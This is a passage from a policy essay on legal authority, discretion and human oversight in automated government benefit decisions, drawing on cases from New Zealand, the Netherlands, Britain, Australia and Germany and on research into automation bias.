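The new Act also strengthened the safeguards by requiring the ministry's standard to cover seven topics, including accuracy, bias and human oversight. The ministry must now consult the Human Rights Commission as well as the Privacy Commissioner before approving the standard. But Parliament set only the topics, and the ministry decides what the standard requires under each. The ministry also approves each system and then operates it, and neither the Commission nor the Commissioner can veto any of this.

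The Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), a statement that accompanied the bill, discloses some of the objections the ministry received. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the general power. An official committee that advises on the design of legislation pointed out the risks of a broad enabling provision. The ministry replied that the safeguards were enough. Menéndez March (2026), in *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival*, a statement for the opposition Green Party, objected that the bill would cover "any and all decisions on benefits". The Human Rights Commission warned that bypassing the select committee had removed a critical step for testing whether the safeguards protect people's rights, according to CCS Disability Action's *A machine should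 never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026).

The government has described narrower uses of the power than the law allows. *Modernising our processes* (2026), from the ministry's service arm, Work and Income, describes the change as allowing more automation of rules-based processes. The ministry also said it would not use generative AI such as ChatGPT, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). These are statements of present intention, and a later chief executive could approve a more ambitious system if it met the standard in force at the time.

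When a law authorises a computer to make decisions, what the computer does can change too. In the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the minister, Louise Upston, stated that the bill did not affect eligibility settings. Before the change, if a caregiver did not reply to the ministry's letter about a child's 18th birthday, the child stayed on the caregiver's benefit until the end of the year. Since 4 September 2026 the ministry has had to remove the child unless the caregiver confirms that the child is still dependent and studying. The test of dependence may be much the same, but a family that does not reply now loses money. The ministry expected to save about $20.5 million over five years.

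The main reason to prefer a narrow list is that Parliament has to consider each kind of decision before a computer can make it. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) advised agencies that Senate scrutiny committees generally expect an Act itself to identify the decisions open to automation, and suggested that agencies consider excluding some functions, such as reviewing other decisions. New Zealand's broad section would not easily meet that expectation. The public can still learn about particular systems there from notices the ministry publishes, but only after it has approved them. The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), for example, announced a system for reviewing two benefits paid to people who care for other people's children.

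### When a statute is not enough

Even a detailed statute can authorise a system that violates people's rights. In 2014 the Netherlands legislated for System Risk Indication (SyRI), a tool to detect welfare and tax fraud. Public bodies could ask the government to combine their records on the residents of an area and run them through a risk model. The model flagged people for closer investigation, and the government kept a register of them. The legislation listed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debt and benefits. The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on proposed laws, had warned that the list was so broad that hardly any personal data fell outside it.

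Civil rights groups sued, and the District Court of The Hague ruled in their favour in February 2020. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a government to interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for a legitimate aim. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was such an aim. They did not decide whether the legislation was clear enough to count as an adequate legal basis, because it failed the necessity test anyway. The government had refused to reveal the risk model and its indicators, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how it worked. The government also did not have to tell people that the system had processed their data. The court saw a risk of bias too, since the government had used SyRI only in poorer districts. It held that the legislation did not strike a fair balance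 and declared that the provisions behind SyRI had no binding effect. The government did not appeal.

Legislation specifically authorised SyRI and contained some safeguards, but it failed because those safeguards were inadequate. An Australian court could not have struck down an equivalent federal statute on the same ground, because Australia has no federal bill of rights. Recommendation 2 therefore rightly separates the question of human rights from the question of legislation. If human rights are not assessed before Parliament passes a law, an Australian court may have no power to consider them afterwards.

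The English case of Bridges, also decided in 2020, concerns how precise the law must be. South Wales Police scanned crowds with cameras and software that compared each face with a watchlist, and deleted the data of people who did not match. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whose face the cameras had probably scanned, brought a claim under Article 8. The police had no statute about facial recognition and relied on their general common-law powers, data protection legislation, a code of practice on surveillance cameras and their own policies. In 2019 the High Court found the common-law powers ample and the framework sufficient.

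The Court of Appeal disagreed about the framework, finding that individual officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. One watchlist category was simply people about whom the police wanted intelligence. The interference was therefore not "in accordance with the law", although the court thought it proportionate on the occasions when Bridges had been present. The judges did not insist on an Act of Parliament, since published policies could have supplied the missing limits on both choices.

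The court also accepted that the law must be more precise when the interference is more serious. That principle applies easily to administrative decisions, although scanning a crowd is not one. For an automatic heating payment, the law needs little more than clear conditions and a way to correct mistakes. If a system selects people for a fraud investigation, the law should at least specify who can come under scrutiny, which data the agency may use and what the person can find out. A clause that only lets an agency "use computer programs" specifies none of this.

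### Is specific legislation worth the trouble?

The existing law is not neutral about technology in its effects. After Pintarich, an officer's refusal is plainly a decision, while an identical refusal by a program may not be. A provision that mentions computers puts the two on the same footing. Critics of such provisions argue that the law should be neutral about technology. Sacher and Santow also favour neutrality in general, since the principles of administrative law apply whatever method an agency uses, and an Act that regulates a particular technology soon goes out of date.

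The argument about neutrality is stronger as a criticism of how legislators write these provisions. "Computer program" covers both a benefit calculator and a machine-learning model, so a clause passed with arithmetic in mind may now authorise systems that legislators did not foresee. They can avoid this by specifying the decisions a computer may make and the conditions it must meet, without specifying the type of software. German federal law, for example, permits a fully automated administrative act only where a legal provision allows it, whatever the technology.

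A different objection is that agencies already have the powers they need. Courts in Britain and Australia have long accepted that officials may act in a minister's name, because no minister could decide thousands of cases personally. On this view, a program is another way for the department to act. Where the criteria are fixed, a person makes the decision by approving the rule, and the program only applies it. This argument is reasonable for a payment formula but weaker for anything less mechanical, and the majority in Pintarich required a conclusion on the particular request.

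A court ruling that automatic grants lacked authority could also cast doubt on hundreds of thousands of correct payments, so express authority protects the people a system has treated properly as well as the agency. Without waiting for a court to rule, the New Zealand ministry told ministers that carrying on without wider authority was not viable, though it withheld parts of its reasoning from the published paper as legally privileged.

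The most practical complaint is that legislating for each system takes too long. Delay matters because making the decisions by hand takes so much staff time. In its impact statement, the ministry estimated that granting the Winter Energy Payment manually would occupy about 600 full-time staff for eight weeks. That is 24,000 eight-hour days for 900,000 grants, or roughly 13 minutes each. Those staff would have less time for people whose cases need a conversation, and applicants would wait longer.

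But these figures show the cost of abandoning automation, not the cost of listing the decisions a computer may make. The ministry compared three options in detail: leaving the law alone, removing automation from everything outside the child support provision, and obtaining a general power. A longer list of permitted decisions was not among them. Parliament did not cause the delay either. Officials finished the impact statement in February 2025 and the bill became law in June 2026, but all its readings took two days at most. A select committee might have added some months, during which the existing payments could have continued as they had for years.

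Parliament also does not need to pass an Act for every system. If a statute authorises a computer to decide a particular kind of application, the agency can replace the software without returning to Parliament. For new kinds of decision, the Act could let ministers add to the list by regulation, subject to a parliamentary veto. The November 2025 drafting note allowed for lists in subordinate legislation, provided the agency justified them in its explanatory material. The New Zealand ministry saw not having to amend secondary legislation later as an advantage of the general power. But an agency that wants to automate the cancellation of disability payments for the first time should at least have to amend secondary legislation.

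## Discretion and whether a system can exercise it

A statute can clearly authorise an agency to cancel a payment by computer and still let the agency choose whether to cancel it. Recommendation 2 therefore also covers whether a system will automate any discretionary element of a decision. An assessor cannot find every such element by searching the statute for the word "may", because officials also make choices when they judge what the facts amount to or decide what to do about a gap in the evidence.

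### Finding the choices in a decision

When the law gives officials discretion, two careful officials who agree on all the facts may lawfully make different decisions, one cancelling a payment and the other leaving it alone. An evaluative judgement, such as whether an excuse was reasonable, gives them less room. The law treats that question as having an answer, which each official has to look for, although they may disagree about what it is.

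An agency may adopt a policy to guide its officials' discretion, but it fetters that discretion if it is unwilling to consider exceptions. In British Oxygen v Minister of Technology (1970), a British ministry could make investment grants but refused them for any item costing less than £25. The company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords let the ministry keep its rule, provided that it would listen to an applicant with something new to say. A program can apply a £25 rule perfectly, but an argument like British Oxygen's will not be considered unless the program's designers have included a way to pass the application to someone who can depart from the rule.

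Some decisions look mechanical but depend on a judgement that somebody else has already made. Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, pays patients an amount that the government sets for each type of medical service. Calculating this rebate takes no judgement, but the law covers only services that the medical profession would generally accept as necessary for the patient's treatment. The software does not check this and relies on the doctor's claim, which investigators may check later. This design is sensible as long as nobody believes that the computer has verified that the treatment was necessary.

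Handling missing information often involves discretion that is easy to overlook. For example, a visa applicant might leave the box for a previous employer blank. If the regulations require a complete form, a program can reject the application as invalid. Otherwise, Australia's Migration Act allows the minister to obtain any further information that he or she considers relevant. An officer could telephone the applicant, find the answer in an attached letter or conclude that the employer does not matter. Designers who make a program refuse every incomplete form have decided in advance never to ask for the missing information.

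The Office of Parliamentary Counsel lists several findings that carry a higher risk when agencies automate them, including whether a person is "fit and proper", whether someone has made reasonable efforts, and whether an action is in the public interest. A computer can count job applications as evidence of effort, but 15 applications may be a poor effort from one person and an impressive one from somebody caring for a dying parent. For a "fit and proper" test, a program can retrieve a criminal record, but deciding whether an assault at 19 makes a 45-year-old unfit to run a childcare centre takes judgement. The public interest is the hardest of these to automate, because a statute often leaves the official to decide which interests count and how much weight each deserves.

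One decision can combine arithmetic, judgement and discretion, so the practical approach is to divide the process into steps and classify each one separately. Most decisions will contain many steps that a computer can safely perform and a few that it perhaps cannot.

### How code moves a choice to the designer

Suppose a law allows an agency to waive a debt if repayment would cause hardship. Forty officers decide these requests by reading each person's letter. The agency then automates the process, and the designers program it to waive the debt of anyone with an income below $900 a fortnight. A woman on $905 who has just paid for a funeral has to repay, while a man on $895 with $300,000 in the bank does not. The discretion the officers used in each case has moved to the designers, who made one choice for everybody before seeing any of the cases.

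The law may not have given a system's designers the power to choose how a discretion is exercised. A statute may let the head of the agency delegate the power to particular officers, while the people who wrote the program may be contractors with no delegation at all. They may also not notice that they are making policy, because a threshold, a default value for a blank field or a list of permitted reasons can look like a technical detail in a specification.

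Yet moving the choice from officers to a designer has advantages. Anyone who reads the specification can see the $900 threshold, whereas perhaps nobody knows what the forty officers regard as hardship. Managers can test the threshold against past files and publish it. A designer can also make the rule less crude by including savings and recent large expenses, though each addition covers only circumstances somebody has thought of.

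Agencies can keep some of these advantages without giving up the discretion. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel suggests that an agency may need to write down the circumstances in which its usual decision-maker would always, or would never, be satisfied about something. A program can then handle those cases and leave the rest to officers. If the discretion concerns hardship, an "always" list that is too broad loses the agency some money, while a "never" list that is too broad harms people whose unusual circumstances the discretion was meant to protect.

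Software can also remove a choice without containing any rule about it. An officer whose screen offers only "excuse accepted" and "excuse rejected" cannot record that the excuse was poor but the penalty would be pointless. Something like this happened to Australian job seekers between 2022 and 2024.

### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Many Australians on unemployment benefits must attend appointments, apply for jobs and complete other tasks known as mutual obligations. Since July 2018 the government has enforced these through the Targeted Compliance Framework, which relies on a largely automated system. Contracted employment service providers record a demerit when a job seeker fails to do a task without a valid reason. After five demerits, the payments agency, Services Australia, assesses whether the person is capable of meeting the requirements. Anyone it finds capable enters the "penalty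 zone", where the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks' payment. The third leads to cancellation of the payment, and the person must reapply and go without payment for four weeks.

Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act governs those penalties. Until 8 April 2022 it required Services Australia to reduce or cancel the payment if the job seeker had persistently failed to meet obligations and had no reasonable excuse. An officer considered the excuse and, if it was inadequate, recorded the failure. The computer then cancelled the payment automatically. On that date Parliament changed "must" to "may", so officers had to decide whether cancellation was an appropriate response even where the excuse was inadequate. The government's explanation to Parliament gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment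 but attends later that day.

The computer system did not change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that the payment still stopped as soon as an officer recorded the failure, and that officers did not consider the new question themselves. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. The Act treats a computer's decisions as those of the departmental head, but this did not make the cancellations lawful, because neither the computer nor any official had exercised the discretion.

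Officials at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which was responsible for the policy, believed the amendment would support what they were already doing, and nobody had decided to ignore the law. The policy team assumed that the lawyers understood the automated process, while the lawyers, who had never meant the amendment to support automated decisions, assumed that the policy team understood the amendment. In April 2021 Services Australia asked what removing "must" would do and said a meeting was "critically important". The department replied that the bill was not meant to change any processes, and after the meeting Services Australia raised no further concerns. The Ombudsman considered that the department's intention could not narrow the broad discretion Parliament had enacted.

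Quality checks did not catch the error either. They mostly tested whether officers' decisions were sound and whether the software followed its business rules, which it did. The department learned of the error in September 2023 only because outside lawyers noticed it while advising on something else. It formally asked for advice almost six weeks later and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after learning of the error, and did not brief the Ombudsman's office until late November.

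The unlawful cancellations under section 42AF(2) affected 964 people. Some outlets print 9,642 because the 964 in the Ombudsman's overview is followed by a small footnote 2. After the July pause, another 45 people automatically lost payments under section 42AM, which covers people who do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks. The department paused those cancellations on 24 September 2024. The total under section 42AM may be far higher, since the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) cites an analysis in *The Guardian* that found more than 300,000 people had lost payments illegally.

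In the second of its two reports, the Ombudsman also counted 985 unlawful decisions affecting the 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but an average of 16% of the people using the employment service over roughly the same period. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

The department's compensation exercise gives some idea of how much the missing discretion mattered. Officials reviewed the old decisions, aiming to pay only people whose benefits would have continued if somebody had exercised the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 they had recommended compensation in 651 cases, about two-thirds of the total, with an average payment of roughly $1,440. If they applied their own test correctly, most of the cancellations were wrong in substance as well as lacking a legally required step.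 The estimate is rough because the reviewers worked from old and often sparse files. The Ombudsman criticised the department for expecting people to find further evidence from up to three years earlier when the mistake had been the government's.

This could have been prevented without an intelligent machine. A second question on the officer's screen, asking whether cancellation was appropriate in the circumstances, would have let a human exercise the discretion, although officers would also have needed training to take the question seriously. An impact assessment before the system's launch in 2018 would not have revealed the problem, because the law then did require cancellation. The duty to assess a system therefore has to apply again when the law changes, even if the software stays the same.

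As a safeguard, the same 2022 Act required the head of the department to make a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, bias, privacy and accessibility. The department drafted one but postponed it after the Robodebt royal commission, to keep it consistent with the planned government-wide rules on automation. The Ombudsman replied that the department could have made the framework and revised it later. The department held a public consultation on a draft in September 2026, and the framework is due to begin in 2027, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Digital Protections Framework and section 40Y guidelines*.

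Cancellations under section 42AF(2) are still on hold. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan (2026), head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, promised human involvement in key parts of the process and proper use of discretion before cancellations resume. He expected them to resume in early 2027. The government has set aside $44 million, largely for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). The department restarted two other parts of the framework on 26 October 2026, including cancellations for failing to reconnect.

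### Legislating for automated discretion

While one department was returning discretion to human decision-makers, Parliament was allowing another agency to automate it. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities, at a cost of more than $50 billion a year. On 19 August 2026, Parliament passed a bill to control the scheme's growth. The Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) records that it received royal assent the next day as Act No. 66 of 2026. Most of the Act concerns eligibility, budgets and fraud, but Schedule 3 allows automated decisions. The Australian Parliament's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) sets the schedule's commencement for the seventh day after assent, which was 27 August.

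The NDIS bill, as introduced, expressly allowed the head of the agency that runs the scheme to use computer programs for action that involves exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to the Senate committee examining the bill, called this unprecedented in Australian law as far as they knew. Section 6A of the social security legislation, for example, does not mention discretion. The NDIS bill's wording removed the doubt about whether Parliament had considered automating it.

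The bill listed some provisions that a computer could apply and let the minister add others by legislative instrument. To add a provision requiring an "evaluative determination", the minister only had to be satisfied that doing so was appropriate. For these determinations, the head of the agency had to write a standard operating procedure, which could automate only the objective elements. An agency might, for instance, instruct the program to refuse any claim for an item that the participant had already received that month. The program would then be applying a rule, and the evaluation would have happened when somebody wrote the procedure.

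This limit makes the provisions less radical than they appear, but its effect depends on how the agency draws the line between objective and evaluative elements. Parliament can disallow most delegated legislation, but not this procedure. Brennan and colleagues also pointed out that every example of automation in the government's explanation involved rejecting a claim. They would allow an exception for exercises of discretion that clearly benefit the person, which is nearly the opposite of the government's examples.

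Brennan and colleagues were also concerned about correcting mistakes. The bill let only the head of the agency replace a computer's decision with the correct or preferable one and barred delegation of that power, so an ordinary officer who saw an error could not use it. The bill stated that the power did not limit other rights of review. But existing law prevents agency heads from reviewing their own decisions, so they thought the restriction on delegation might in effect limit internal review, and asked for clarification.

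Parliament amended the bill before passing it. *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's summary of the amendments the government moved in the Senate, lists none about automated decisions. *NDIS Bill 2026 passes into law* (2026), by Plan Partners, a company that provides services under the scheme, lists among the changes that participants can still have a person review an automated decision. An independent review, due to start in October 2027, must consider the Act's effect on rights of review and appeal.

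The agency's plans for assessing what support people need also raise the question of who decides. Under the model the government announced in 2025, a trained assessor would interview the participant using a tool called I-CAN. Staff could no longer amend the support plan the tool generates, and could only request another assessment with different inputs. Aged care assessors already have to accept the result of a similar tool. An agency spokesperson argued that I-CAN is not an automated system because trained people carry out the assessments. Brennan and colleagues replied that a person's involvement makes a process less automated only if that person has real power over the outcome. Their argument is stronger, because the interviewer collects the evidence but has no say in how it is weighed.

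Germany took a more restrictive approach in 2017. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act allowed a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permitted it and the authority had neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of appreciation (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). The second condition did not rule out decisions that involve a good deal of judgement, because German courts normally decide for themselves what vague terms such as "reliability" require, and an authority has a margin of appreciation only in special situations, such as marking an examination. The section also did not apply to a program that only recommends an outcome to an official.

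In Germany, welfare decisions come under a separate code, which does not expressly ban automated discretion. Section 31a of its tenth book allows full automation where there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the person supplies and the automatic process would miss. If Australia had applied that second requirement to job seekers, someone would have had to consider what they said about their circumstances before cancelling their payments. The requirement gives people more protection than section 35a does because it covers facts that the computer misses, however the law classifies the decision.

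### Whether a machine can weigh a case

Judges have disagreed about whether a computer could exercise discretion. Justice Melissa Perry of the Federal Court of Australia doubted in 2017 that machines could handle questions of discretion. Robert French, a former Chief Justice of Australia, saw a kind of discretionary function in machine learning.

Perry's doubt is hard to answer for a rules-based system, which cannot give weight to a circumstance that nobody listed. French's view is more plausible for a system trained on past decisions, since no programmer assigns the weights. But an agency needs discretion most when a person's case is unlike earlier ones, and the training data may include nothing comparable.

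Language models have weakened this objection. They can read a handwritten letter or a file of medical reports and respond to a fact that no designer anticipated. Brennan and colleagues argued that even sophisticated AI systems can rarely assess individual circumstances with any nuance because they rely on patterns in data. That is too confident as a general claim about current models. The agency proposing a system should show how well it performs on the type of case it would handle.

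The best-known experiments tested legal rather than welfare decisions. Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. Different versions of the case varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's ruling followed precedent. The judges responded to sympathy, while the model, like law students before it, responded to precedent. Their *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5 and a dispute over a car accident. The model reached the legally correct result every time, while the 61 judges in the original experiment did so about half the time.

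These results favour the model where there is a correct legal answer, but they do not settle whether it could exercise discretion. Sympathy for the defendant was legally irrelevant in the war crimes case, so it was right to ignore it. But when an officer decides whether to cut off someone's only income, the law expects the officer to consider the person's hardship. A more useful experiment would give models and trained officers the same job seekers' files, compare their decisions with those of a careful panel, and then change one relevant fact at a time to see whether each takes it into account. Testers could also reword each file without changing its facts, to check that the model's answers do not depend on the wording.

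### Inconsistent officials

People who favour automation often start from the failings of human judgement. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag compared decisions by American immigration judges. Colombians seeking asylum in the Miami court had an 88% chance of success before one judge and a 5% chance before another. Differences between the cases are very unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the outcome depended heavily on which judge heard the case.

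The Australian evidence is more ambiguous. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures that employment providers had reported for people in the penalty zone, and overturned 27% of them after talking to the job seeker. In the three months from July 2024, it found that 51% of the people it assessed were not capable of meeting requirements that providers had set. These figures show that providers were often wrong, but not that two providers would have treated the same person differently. When Services Australia found someone not capable, the main reason in 60% of cases was information the job seeker had only just disclosed.

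A computer working from the provider's records would have had the same gaps in its information and would have repeated many of the mistakes more consistently. The conversation brought out the facts, but it also introduced unfairness. In the examples the Ombudsman's staff examined, the outcome depended most on how well job seekers could argue their case and how willing they were to tell a stranger about their lives, so an articulate person with a minor illness might do better than a frightened person with a serious one.

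Consistency is valuable only if the common standard is a good one. Suppose 100 people miss an appointment because their bus did not arrive, and all of them deserve to keep their payments. If officers accept the excuse from 60 of them, the other 40 wrongly lose their payments. A program that rejects all 100 is consistent but does more harm than the officers, while one that accepts all 100 does better. A program's designers can plan for this excuse because it is common. The case for automation is strongest for repeated situations like this, where inconsistency is hard to defend and a written rule can capture what matters.

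Agencies can also use computers to improve human decisions without replacing them. A program can identify officers who cancel payments far more often than colleagues with similar cases, or find past files that resemble the case an officer is deciding. Managers then have to find out whether the unusual officer is careless or is noticing things that colleagues miss. This approach costs more than letting the program decide, so an agency that mainly wants to save money may not choose it.

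### Whether a person is owed a human judgement

If tests showed that a model exercised a particular discretion better than officers did, with fewer mistakes and less bias, an opponent who had objected only that machines judge badly should withdraw the objection. Someone who still objected would be making a different claim, that a person facing a serious loss is entitled to have another human consider the case. Evidence about how well machines judge can neither prove nor refute that claim.

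One reason for accepting the claim is that a human official can be held responsible in a way that software cannot. The official has to justify the choice, may lose their job over it and has some idea of what it would mean to go without income for a month. Another is that discretion includes mercy, and many people think forgiveness from a machine is not really forgiveness. The democratic argument is that when Parliament leaves a choice open, it trusts an official to deal with circumstances it did not foresee, and it may not have intended to pass that trust to a software supplier.

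The best reply is that wrongly losing an income is worse than losing it without human attention. A job seeker would probably prefer an accurate program to a hurried officer who gets the answer wrong, and insisting on the officer for the sake of dignity harms the job seeker for somebody else's principle. An official's involvement also does not guarantee human judgement. Officers were involved in the 964 job seekers' cases at the last stage, and none of them considered whether cancellation was appropriate.

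The claim is most persuasive where the decision would take something away, the law leaves a real choice, and the person can add something that is not in the file. In those cases an official should hear the person and be able to prevent the loss, even if a model does most of the analysis. The claim is much weaker for a grant, or for a penalty that follows directly from agreed facts, and accuracy should count for more there.

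Australian courts have yet to settle whether a human must exercise every discretion personally. The Ombudsman's guide therefore advises agencies not to automate discretions until they have independent legal advice. A statute like the NDIS legislation can change the legal position, but even when Parliament permits automation, the system may judge poorly and the people affected may fairly object to being judged by a machine.

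### Questions for an assessor

A system's designers will often describe it honestly as applying rules, because they no longer notice the choices they made in writing them. An assessor can look for those choices by asking:

- Which words in the law call for judgement, such as "may", "reasonable", "appropriate" or "satisfied", and which step in the process deals with each of them?
- Could two careful officers with the same file lawfully reach different outcomes? If so, where in the process would they part?
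- What does the system do when a box is empty, a document is missing or two records disagree?
- Who chose each threshold and default, and did that person have legal authority to make the choice?
- When an officer records a finding, what happens automatically, and can the officer prevent it? In the Targeted Compliance Framework, this question alone would have exposed the fault.
- How often did officers depart from the usual outcome before automation? If they made an exception in 4% of cases and the system makes none, the agency has probably removed a discretion.
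- If someone raises a fact that the designers did not expect, who will read it, and can that person change the outcome?
- Has the law changed since anyone last compared it with the software?

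## Human involvement before a decision takes effect

Recommendation 2 also covers whether human decision-makers can review a system's decisions appropriately, but not when they should do so. A check before a decision takes effect can spare someone a wrongful loss that a later check could only reverse, usually after the person has complained. To prevent a mistake, an official must notice it and be free to correct it, and both depend on the job the agency has given that official.

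### What each job requires

An official may make the decision and use the system only for advice. A caseworker considering a carer's payment might read the application, telephone the applicant and look at the system's recommendation. She needs the original documents, enough time to form a view, and enough knowledge of the law and the system's weaknesses to tell when the recommendation may be wrong. She may also do better if she makes a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation, a method that Green (2021) considered promising in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

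Other officials only approve outputs. The system produces a complete decision, which takes effect only when an officer accepts it. An officer who approves 200 outputs in a 7.5-hour day has two and a quarter minutes for each, enough to read a summary but seldom a file. Approvers therefore need time most of all, but they also need the evidence behind each output and a screen that lets them reject it or ask for more information.

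Officials who override automated outputs do not look at every case, so something has to flag the doubtful ones. According to *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent they are. Officials also need the authority to change an output, which Australia's aged care assessors lack.

Finally, someone may monitor the system as a whole, looking at error rates, complaints and overrides across thousands of cases. This takes statistical skill, a regular sample of cases for which someone has worked out the right answer, and the power to suspend the system. A monitor could have asked why most people were not replying to Robodebt letters, a pattern that an officer approving the letters one at a time might have missed.

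In all of these jobs, people need to be able to disagree with the system without being penalised. Agencies can discourage disagreement without meaning to. If accepting an output takes one click, but rejecting it means writing a justification and finding a supervisor to sign it, an officer whose manager counts finished cases will learn to accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with the help of AI suggestions were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not harm the careers of staff whose managers measure their speed, and that training should include cases the system got wrong.

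Official descriptions often hide these differences. For example, stating only that a human has the final say does not show whether that person reads the file. A public register of algorithms describes Avola, a tool used in benefit decisions, as support for caseworkers who have the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", since caseworkers may feel compelled to accept a result that looks objective.

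### How well people check

Green, then at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a computer. Another 14 emphasised human discretion. One of these was Canada's rule that a human must make the final decision in high-impact cases. The other seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He concluded that all 41 relied on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms, and that most of the evidence contradicted this assumption.

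People can fail by trusting a system too much or too little. London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, commonly to detain people whom the tool had recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green also cited experiments in which explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Training reduces over-reliance but does not eliminate it.

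Officers can over-rely on an automated system in two ways, which call for different remedies. Those with automation bias tend to follow the system too readily, whatever it recommends, while those with selective adherence tend to follow it when it confirms a stereotype and question it when it does not. Extra time may help with automation bias, but an officer with selective adherence could use it to find reasons to doubt only the recommendations that don't fit the stereotype.

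Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In the second, they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance from either source if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

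The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither tendency. They took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits, and the researchers suggested that this had made officials more alert. If they are right, which is plausible, the result may not apply to officials elsewhere, or to the same officials once the scandal fades.

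The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals with AI advice that really was discriminatory. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to do sums for five minutes and to play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. They then trained models on the results to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out both.

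Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. Of these, 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. Those with advice followed both kinds about equally. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. This is closer to distrust of algorithms than to automation bias.

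The advice still affected who was chosen. Professionals working alone favoured women, those advised by a fair model showed no gender bias, and those advised by a generic model discriminated against women and Italians. The fair models did not remove nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with AI advice as without it.

The researchers had warned the professionals that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, so they did not simply overlook the discrimination. They were also paid according to how well their chosen applicants performed, which gave them a reason to accept biased but accurate advice. Officials have no such financial incentive, though those who must meet a savings target may be in a similar position. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness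 and asked for better guidance on when to override the model's advice. The EU Policy Lab's summary of the study, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommended moving from reliance on individual overseers to an integrated system that monitors outcomes and gives decision-makers data on their own performance and biases.

University of Washington researchers simulated biased AI recommendations and asked people to pick three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five had equal credentials, and names or affiliations signalled their race. The participants' choices mirrored the bias in the recommendations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Together with the Joint Research Centre's result, this is good evidence that adding a human reviewer does not cancel out a system's discrimination.

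Some people do improve on a system's advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, includes a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, apparently by using information the tool did not have. But *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

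The most encouraging recent result comes from using AI to help reviewers check documents. American courts often rule for a creditor by default because the debtor has not responded, and a reviewer then has to check whether the creditor's documents support the claim. A welfare agency is in a similar position when someone ignores a debt notice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that, in a study of 204 cases, reviewers with an AI assistant that pointed them to the relevant passages were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 24% to 34% faster than reviewers without it. The relative gain in accuracy was 6.0%, which implies a rise from roughly 88% to 94%. Green's pessimism now looks too general, because many of the studies he relied on asked people to judge predictions about the future, which are much harder to verify than whether a contract is in the file.

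### When checking reduces errors

In this invented example, a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks every case, corrects 40% of the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct outputs. The reviewer therefore corrects 20 errors but introduces 19 new ones. The agency ends up with 49 errors, so paying for 1,000 reviews has reduced the total by only one.

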